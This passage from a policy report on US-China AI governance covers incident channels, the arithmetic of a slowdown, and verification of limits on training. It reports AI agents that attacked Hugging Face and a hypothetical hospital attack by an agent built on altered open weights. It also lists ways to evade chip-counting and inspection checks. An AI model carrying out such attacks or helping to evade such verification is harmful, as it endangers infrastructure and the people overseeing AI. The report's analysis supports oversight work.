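| Hospital and its investigators | Which systems failed, and that commands arrived faster than anyone can type | Describe the attack and guess at the model |
| US government | The same, plus where the attacking servers seem to be | Ask the third country for help; warn Beijing and ask what it knows |
| Chinese developer | Nothing, because the agent never used its service | Search its own customer accounts; help identify the altered model |
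| Chinese government | Whether its own agencies were involved, if they tell each other | Deny involvement; report similar attacks in China |
| Third country and its data centre | Who rented the chips, once someone asks | Cut off the agent; hand over records |

Only the third country can stop the agent at its source, and it is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. The incident resembles one of Chan's examples, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, so it would probably pass any threshold. But it would not be reported under Triolo's rules, because no AI company is running the model. The hospital would have to give the first warning. No one could place the incident in one of Sisson's categories on the first day either. The group wanted to extort someone but may not have meant to hit a hospital, and investigators might not know that a group existed.

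US officials would have several reasons to suspect China. The model is Chinese, and state-linked Chinese hackers have used Chinese models in real attacks. Frudd reports that Bessent has also claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, but Bessent is the senior American in the AI dialogue. An official who shares his view could easily treat the origin of the weights as evidence of who sent the agent, even though it is very little evidence when anyone can download them.

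Beijing could also misread the situation. If Washington asked it to withdraw the model, Chinese officials would have to say they can't. An American unfamiliar with open weights might mistake that for a refusal, and the Chinese might see the request as a pretext for sanctions.

How much would a reply from Beijing help? Suppose US officials think there is a probability *P* that the Chinese state is responsible. If a guilty government would send a given reply with probability *g*, and an innocent one with probability *i*, the officials' suspicion after receiving it should be

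P′ = Pg / (Pg + (1 − P)i).

If *P* is 30%, a bare denial leaves suspicion at 30%, because a guilty government would deny it as readily as an innocent one. Evidence that the Americans can check would cut suspicion to 7% if an innocent government could supply it six times in ten and a guilty one could fake it one time in ten. If a guilty government were twice as likely to stay silent as an innocent one, an unanswered message would raise suspicion to 46%. These numbers are invented, but the order of the results would not change under most other choices.

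Beijing would lack evidence in this case. If the agent had used a Chinese company's online service, Beijing could have passed on that company's logs, but a private copy of the model leaves no logs in China. Technical help might be the most useful reply. The developer could help investigators work out which published model the attackers had altered, and Chinese security agencies could check whether the same servers had attacked hospitals in China. A victim in China would make it less likely that Beijing was behind the attack.

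In the reverse case, an agent running on a US company's closed model damages a Chinese hospital. The company could stop the agent, read its instructions and, if it cooperated, give Washington an explanation within hours. The channel would be much more useful in this case. But because of this difference, American companies would supply most of the detailed information, which may make Washington reluctant to share it. The two governments could reduce the imbalance by agreeing that Chinese developers will help investigate attacks on request, and by involving the countries where attackers rent their chips.

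### How much further can the two governments go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that the US leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which leaves little room for cooperation. Chan is more hopeful. He says Trump is confident that the US is ahead, which makes it easier for him to approve talks. Both views could be right if being ahead makes leaders willing to talk, but unwilling to give anything up while the lead is narrow. Even Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

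Events in November mostly support McGuire. On the 15th, the State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains. VOA paraphrased China's foreign ministry as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". The new chip rule followed a day later. Then, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence and would not allow it, while Xi asked for coordination, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports.

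Trump's statement leaves more room for cooperation with China than it seems to. He and Kratsios object to global institutions with authority over American companies, but a communication line between two governments has no such authority. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the day after his speech. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, so his stated position has changed. Xi's call for coordination is no more binding than Trump's words, and it is easier for him to make because China is behind in AI. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks to CNBC fit that view, since he praised the military understanding and said that the US "must stay ahead" in the same interview.

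A modest channel could be useful even if neither side gives up the race. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. A channel would give them a way to try. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start more simply, with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. This would require little of either country and could expose misunderstandings, such as the belief that a developer can recall weights it has released, before an emergency.

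The governments risk treating an announced channel as a working one. The Board of Trade is a rough guide to timing. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May, it began operating in late September, and its farm group first met in November. At the same pace, an incident channel agreed in September would start work around the end of January 2027. If it still has no staff, no definition of an incident and no test messages by spring, McGuire's limit will look like the right one.

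The leaders may meet again before then. The G20 summit takes place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had announced Xi would attend. New technologies are among the main themes, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026), but Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress is more likely to come from a meeting between the two presidents. Publishing the names of the two offices that will answer the channel, and a date for its first test, would be more useful than a new principle or another promise of guardrails.

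## Could the two countries limit or slow frontier AI, and check each other?

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to refrain from building anything. US companies could slow down without an agreement. How long they could do so before a Chinese company overtook them depends on their lead, which most estimates from 2026 put at four to eight months, and on whether Chinese developers slowed down too.

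### If only US companies slowed down

Let a month of progress be the distance the frontier moves in a month at its normal pace. Suppose US companies start with a lead of *L* months and work at a fraction *r* of their normal pace for *t* months. If Chinese developers keep their own pace, they gain 1 − r months in every month. If a share *s* of their progress comes from following new US models, that share slows along with the US, and they gain only (1 − r)(1 − s). The lead at the end is

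L′ = L − t(1 − r)(1 − s).

The table shows the US lead, in months, after one year. A minus sign means China is ahead, and "half dependent" means half of Chinese progress comes from following the US.

| Lead at the start | US at half speed, China independent | US at half speed, China half dependent | US stops, China independent | US stops, China half dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | −8 | −2 |
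| 6 months | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 8 months | 2 | 5 | −4 | 2 |

The formula oversimplifies dependence. Chinese developers could keep learning from US models already on sale, so they wouldn't slow down at once. They would have less to learn from those models as they caught up, and would need their own advances to get ahead.

A second calculation, based on ChinaTalk's estimates, takes this into account. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers had no US models, training data or methods to follow. This builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, which estimates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give the US companies a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese companies make up half of it. If the US frontier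 froze, Chinese developers could approach it by imitation but would need 13 to 14 months to pass it on their own. If US companies continued at half speed, overtaking them would take a little over two years.

IFP had little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with R1. If Chinese developers gain much less from following US labs than IFP thinks, they would still catch up within six or seven months once US labs stopped completely.

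A partial slowdown may set a US developer back less than expected, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Under the growth rates assumed earlier for chips and algorithms, a developer that gave up half its compute would face a one-time delay of about three months.

US companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If they waited an extra six months and Chinese developers depend heavily on released models, those developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap between the two countries' public models would hardly change. If Chinese developers don't depend on them heavily, the public gap would shrink by six months, but US companies would still have the better models in private. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the US lead, counting unreleased models, and perhaps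 widen it. It expects limits on compute or automated research to reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for China.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar lag, saying that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. The calculation can't settle this disagreement because it measures how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, not how much a month of lead matters. A month could matter enormously if the first company to automate AI research then improves too fast for others to catch up, but much less if Chinese companies keep matching US models half a year later.

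### An extra year or two

The best-known call for a slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dated 12 September 2026. His first reason is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second is July's attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, might be able to take over the entire internet.

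Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study, but today's models do show it. He thinks that if slowing down gave companies "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of disaster, though he does not want them to stop training.

US companies could perhaps manage the first year of Amodei's one-to-two-year delay by themselves, but the second would require Chinese restraint or something else that slowed China down. By the formula above, US companies that give up *D* months of progress stay ahead only if *s* is at least 1 − L/D. With a six-month lead, at least half of Chinese progress would have to depend on the US for a one-year delay, and three-quarters for a two-year delay. ChinaTalk's estimates also put one year just within reach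 and two years well out of reach. If the delay outlasted the lead, a Chinese company would reach the critical level first, and further US caution would gain no more time.

Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

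Employees of the leading US companies had made a more modest request on 28 July. The signatories of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (1,324 by Willison's count) want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. According to the letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow development deliberately. Developing those tools would reduce the US lead little, if at all, so the arithmetic above is not an argument against the letter.

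A company that slows down alone also falls behind its American rivals, long before China catches up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders who think a slowdown may soon be necessary but feel that no company can risk going first. A US law could solve that problem without Beijing's help.

### What the two countries could agree to

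Amodei imagines four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The terms below run roughly from least to most demanding.

| Term | What the two sides would have to settle | What each would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests above a threshold | Which models and dangers, and who runs the tests | That the tested model is the one people use |
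| No publication of weights above a danger level | The level, and how to measure it | What appears on public sites |
| Limits on large training runs | A cap on compute, and how it changes over time | How many chips each side has and what they do |
| Limits on automated AI research | How much of the work AI may do by itself | Daily work inside the companies |
| Mutual pause | What stops, and what would end the pause | All large-scale training |

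Testing would require the smallest sacrifice from each side. US and Chinese companies already test models before release, though seldom to the same standard, and neither country would have to give up a model that passed.

A common cap on training runs would affect the two countries unequally. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, while US companies may already have reached 10²⁶ or more. A cap of 10²⁶ could immediately stop US developers from scaling up but leave Chinese developers room to grow fivefold, which would take about a year at the growth rate assumed earlier. If the two sides limited growth instead, the US would keep its advantage, and Beijing would have to agree in writing to stay behind. Japan accepted similar terms in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3,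 but it resented the lower figure and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

The cap would also have to fall over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same amount of compute will achieve nine times as much after two years. The cap would have to cover more than pre-training, too. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share will have risen from about 5% to 55%.

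Limits on automated research most directly target the process that worries Amodei, but they are the hardest to define. He compares his proposed speed limit to SALT, the US-Soviet talks that produced limits on nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier either. Inspectors could instead measure inputs, such as the compute that AI agents use for experiments. Amodei concedes that companies might get around such limits. For example, if the rule allowed only human-led research, a company could have an engineer approve each of an agent's ideas with a click.

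A mutual pause is appealing because it is simple. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and more than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety covered it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China that would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* suggests that the two countries prepare for a pause in advance by agreeing on a red line that would trigger it and on the safety methods that would allow progress to resume. People could keep using existing models during the pause. To enforce the pause, each government would have to be able to tell whether the other's chips were training a new model or only running an old one.

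### How each side could check the other

Inspectors would begin with the chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and few factories can make them. Each country would declare the serial number and location of every advanced chip it owns, and the other would check the list against factory and sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, which are hard to detect. The two sides would first have to define an AI chip in a way that keeps manufacturers from evading the rules with products just outside the definition.

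The chip count would need to be very accurate. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 30,000 Nvidia H200 chips a little over three months. If a country had a million H200s and inspectors missed 3% of them, those 30,000 chips would be enough for such a run. Outsiders don't yet agree even on how many H200s are waiting in Hong Kong.

The next step is to find the data centres. Thirty thousand H200s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Analysts can compare satellite photographs of construction, power lines and cooling equipment with electricity records, where they have them. But an aluminium smelter uses several times as much power and could hide a data centre of that size. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about four megawatts over the same period, which is ordinary for a factory. Satellite photographs of a known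 data centre also don't show what its chips are computing.

Inspectors would therefore have to go inside, where they could count the chips, check serial numbers and examine the cables. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can answer customers' requests by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses limits on the networking equipment between chips. If chips could exchange data quickly only within small groups, they could still run a finished model but would struggle to pre-train a large one. These limits would constrain reinforcement learning less, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks. Researchers are also developing ways to train over slow connections.

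Chips could also supply some of the evidence. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key built in at the factory. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already prove in this way that they are genuine and run approved software, but they can't yet prove which model they trained. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then check the fingerprints against this record, for instance by repeating parts of the run.

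Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had fingerprints that matched no declared run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time. But each government would have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies, including Nvidia and Huawei. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and they would presumably be at least as suspicious of a chip built to report on its owner.

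People inside the companies may notice things that instruments don't detect. Suppose 500 people work on a forbidden project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 92%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one report falls to 22%. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be much more useful for checking the United States than for checking China, where exposing a state secret can bring a long prison sentence. The United States would want stronger technical checks on China to compensate.

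| Method | Status in late 2026 | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales and customs records exist, but no shared register | Smuggling, undeclared production, chips just outside the definition |
| Imagery and power use | Governments and researchers use both | Small sites, sites inside factories, work spread over several places |
| Inspections | Routine at nuclear sites; none between the US and China for AI | Undeclared sites, new cables after the visit |
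| Attesting hardware | Proof of identity exists; proof of what a chip computed is experimental | Tampering, older chips without the feature |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in some places, including California | Intimidation, very small teams |

Each method covers some of the others' gaps. A secret data centre needs undeclared chips, a power supply and staff, and a government would have to hide all of them for months. Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches. Some are built into chips, some use separate devices attached to the chips, and some depend on people. They add that many of the technologies still have to be built or properly tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that very capable AI might help a cheating country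 defeat the checks.

Giving inspectors enough access could prove harder than building the technology to verify a limit. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed have begun work at Anthropic, and in his first essay he presented them as the key to verifying any slowdown. Zvi reports that companies are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Neither country's companies would readily show the other's inspectors more than they show these friendly outsiders, so an agreement would probably need tools that can confirm a limit is being followed without revealing the model.

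### What open weights do to an agreement

An agreement signed in 2027 would come too late for the models already published. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 will remain available, and developers could build something more dangerous from either one, just as GLM-5.3 was built from GLM-5.2's base model.

Further training can take so little compute that it escapes notice. If it took 5% as much compute as the largest Chinese training run so far, 400 H200s could do it in about ten weeks. A monitoring system that looks for clusters of thousands of chips would miss them. Frontier companies now use a far larger share of compute for post-training, so a group with 400 chips probably couldn't match their results, but it might not need to if it only wanted to improve one ability.

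Copies of the published models are also in countries that would not have signed the agreement, including Russia and Japan. If the US and China paused for two years, developers elsewhere could keep improving those models until they approached the level at which the frontier had stopped. The two countries might tolerate that during a short pause, but a long one would have to include at least the other countries with many advanced chips.

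But publication is much easier to observe than training. A company that publishes weights has to put them where people can find them, and foreign governments can then download and test them. A limit on publishing dangerous weights would prohibit only what other countries can see, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did. According to The New Indian Express, the treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not.

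If the two countries checked open-weight models only after release, they would detect violations too late. An illegal release gives everyone the model, unlike an illegal nuclear test, whose fallout can be detected without enabling others to build a bomb. A limit on releases would therefore have to include testing models before publication, with their refusals removed. The two countries could define the danger level by test results, such as how often a model completes a whole attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot's decision to let British and American institutes test Kimi K3 before its release suggests that some companies would cooperate.

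A government might also let someone upload the weights anonymously, then deny knowing about it. Researchers could often tell which company's model it was, but not whether a thief, an employee or an official had released it.

A limit on open models would fall mostly on Chinese companies, because US companies keep their best models closed, so Beijing would want something in return. The limit also wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a US company uses privately. A fairer bargain might require the same tests before a US company offers a closed model to the public, or give China some access to chips. The limit needn't be a ban on open models, which even Anthropic says it has never advocated, according to Willison. Beijing could enforce the limit through its draft export rules, which would let it require licences for the largest models.

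### Race, bargain or threaten?

Neither government has accepted the idea of a slowdown. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's essay in September, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He rejected Amodei's call to hold China back but neither accepted nor ruled out a limit on both countries. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the US was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

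The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome for the two players depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Both may pause, both may race, the leader may pause while the follower races, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. Verification helps most in the last case, and better inspections won't change the outcome if both would rather race. Trump's remark implies a very large advantage for the winner, the assumption that makes an agreement hardest to reach.

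Amodei and Anthropic want to extend the US lead and then negotiate. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, by the formula above. Qian objects that no lead will ever feel long enough, because people who fear losing to China can always point to its electricity supply or its engineers, even when its models are months behind. Trying to get ahead first could then postpone a slowdown forever. China also has to agree to negotiate, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side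 if the US restricts China's access to compute at the same time. In the KU Leuven model, having fewer chips doesn't make a follower stop sprinting; it stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe.

Others would try for an agreement while the gap between the two countries is small. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has more reason than the US to want a pause because it is losing the race, and that governments could at least prepare a framework to use after a serious accident. But a small gap also makes cheating more tempting, since a few months of secret work could be enough to take the lead. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objects that no inspector could verify compliance in a country as large and closed as China, so an agreement would slow only the United States. This objection is strong against a full pause today but much weaker against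 a limit on publishing weights, because anyone with an internet connection could monitor compliance.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain both countries without an agreement. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the project could soon give the rival dominance. It would start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, might physically attack data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, both should be deterred from trying for dominance. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

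The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the most important point, which is knowing when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's training run had become intolerable, and it could easily be wrong. It would need much of the same information as an arms inspector, without an inspector's access. Sabotage might also gain only a few months if the developer had copies of the weights elsewhere, and it could do nothing about models already downloaded. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war. Sabotage is plausible as a last resort, and the fear of it may encourage some caution, but governments would need clear red lines and working hotlines to keep it from making a crisis worse. Washington and Beijing have announced no such red lines, and the incident channel they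 agreed on in September was reportedly not yet operating in mid-November.

Those who reject limits altogether say that the US would give up medical and economic benefits and might gain nothing in return. Rejecting limits also requires neither trust in Beijing nor inspectors. But staying ahead of China doesn't protect the US from its own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the US was ahead. Faster progress at the frontier also means that a Chinese company will publish the weights of a comparable model sooner, and if the lag stays the same, defenders get no extra time to prepare.

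A government can start building the means to verify a limit before it chooses among these strategies. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are unsure how serious the risks of automated research will be, and recommend steps that would do little harm if those fears proved exaggerated. A joint US-Chinese trial of chip counting at one volunteer data centre in each country would fit that description. It would show whether their inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary use, without committing either country to slowing down.

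## What can scientists, companies and international bodies do?

Chinese and American scientists could design a joint chip-counting trial before either government agreed to hold one. Participants in unofficial talks can't commit their governments to anything, but they can speak more freely than diplomats, and some advise officials at home.

### Red lines from Beijing, a warning from London

The best-known series of unofficial talks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

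In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists at the March 2024 Beijing meeting proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its developers about these dangers. They also said no system should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious losses. They asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Outsiders would struggle to check this spending because companies seldom publish such figures.

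Some models had probably crossed the cyberattack line by the summer of 2026, including Kimi K3 and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. No government had made this line a rule, so Moonshot was free to publish K3's weights.

In London, the scientists predicted that within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They thought biological misuse would follow soon after. The evidence since then is mixed. GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack with little human help, but that help came from Anthropic's researchers. The group behind the ARTEX attacks had links to the Chinese state.

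### Did officials take up their words?

Official Chinese texts share some language with IDAIS, but this is poor evidence of influence. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the Shanghai statement of July 2025 as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but China's foreign ministry had already used that phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month IDAIS first met. The term "red line" is also poor evidence, because Chinese officials had long used it in other areas, such as environmental policy.

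A closer match came in July 2026, when the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The London group had made protecting that infrastructure a priority about six weeks earlier. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown in April how quickly cyber abilities were growing, so Chinese officials could have reached the same conclusion independently.

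The London scientists also asked states to recognise that the spread of cyberattack and biological abilities threatens them all. The White House promised talks on "risks and benefits" and an incident channel in its September text on AI, but the text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), mentions neither threat.

Scientists have access to Chinese officials. Concordia AI reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton privately discussed safety with some of them at the 2025 Shanghai conference. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the same conference that AI could escape control by improving itself. The warnings reach people with power, but outsiders can't tell how much those people act on them.

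The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a quieter exchange on AI and national security since 2019, which includes former officials. In 2024 the group published shared definitions of AI terms. The US and Chinese governments needed similar definitions in September 2026, when they announced an incident channel but did not define what counts as an incident.

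The exchange may also have helped prepare the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, because its members had discussed military AI for years. But the United States had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the idea didn't depend on the exchange. Unofficial talks seem most useful for preparing wording that officials can use when their leaders want an agreement.

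### International bodies

| Body | Status in late 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Presented its first report in July | Wants the UN to lead on AI | Voted against appointing its members |
| UN Global Dialogue | Met in July; meets again in May 2027 | Wants the UN to lead on AI | Sent a White House adviser; opposes global governance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July | Founder and host | Not a member |
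| Network of government AI institutes | Has run joint tests since 2024 | Not a founding member | Founding member |
| AI summits | Fourth held in New Delhi in February; Switzerland hosts the next in 2027 | Signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations | Signed all but Paris |

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. This fivefold gap is much smaller than the 16-fold gap that the Institute for Progress estimates between the leading companies, though the two figures measure different things. To negotiate a cap on training runs, the two countries would need figures they both accept. A plausible source is an international panel such as the UN's, which has 40 members and is chaired by Bengio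 and the journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its chairs think these would politicise its evidence. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against them.

The United States also did not back the 2026 edition of an older scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, though it had supported earlier editions. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

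The Global Dialogue brings together all 193 UN members, but its current mandate covers only one more session. In consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments with those priorities are unlikely to support limits on open weights, which give them capable models almost for free.

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But China set up WAICO outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN hasn't treated WAICO as a rival. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind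 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

WAICO's founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said few African countries had joined, which seems wrong, since the news site Arab48 counts ten among the 29 founders. China's most concrete offer at the launch was 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, which may be useful but doesn't make any model safer.

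The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, whose 24 members cooperate on supply chains for chips and minerals. Some people at the Brookings discussion feared that the two groups would divide the world into blocs. Kazakhstan, however, has joined both.

Nine countries and the EU founded the network of government AI institutes in November 2024, without China. In an early exercise, members shared British software and Singapore's Project Moonshot toolkit (unrelated to the Beijing company Moonshot AI) to test models. In December 2025, they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

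US membership in the network hasn't guaranteed cooperation, even with allies. The Trump administration blocked US companies from giving UK AISI early access to their models and didn't lift the block until 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Although China isn't in the network, the Chinese company Moonshot let two members test Kimi K3.

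The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Their most useful result was probably the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, because outsiders could check whether a company had published a safety framework by the deadline. Z.ai signed the commitments but missed the deadline. Governments' declarations have been easier to sign, but it is harder to check whether governments follow them. The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, and the one it signed in New Delhi required little of any signatory.

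Experts at the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

### What can rivals share safely?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers in joint safety research. Such research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification tools and shared protocols, which include incident reporting standards, easier to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure. They did not assess alignment techniques separately, but the same dangers apply.

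| What to share | Main danger | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Reveals how to get more out of a model, or what makes a weapon work | Share testing software; test the same open-weight model separately |
| Verification tools | Reveals details of chips and data centres; may contain a hidden back door | Develop them in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Alignment techniques | Makes the rival's models more useful as well as safer | Share methods that mainly prevent misuse |
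| Incident data | Reveals a victim's weaknesses or how to repeat the attack | Agree on definitions and report forms; leave out technical details |

Evaluation is riskier than it looks because testers try to get a model's best performance. Some years ago, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers have since built the idea into their products. A tester who shares a similar technique today may help others improve their models. A good test question about biological weapons can also reveal which part of the work an expert considers hard.

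Open weights remove some of these difficulties. CAISI and a Chinese institute could both download GLM-5.3, run the same public tests on their own servers and compare scores, without either showing the other a secret model. Even this would be useful, because it would show whether their results agree. CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differed by only a few points, but if American and Chinese testers got 20% and 50%, they would have to find out why before they could agree on a danger threshold for publishing weights.

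Alignment is the hardest area to separate from capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The method reduces harmful answers, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Work on making refusals harder to remove is a better candidate for sharing, because it adds little to what a model can do and Chinese developers need it most. Researchers would have to be careful about publishing the attacks they used to test these safeguards.

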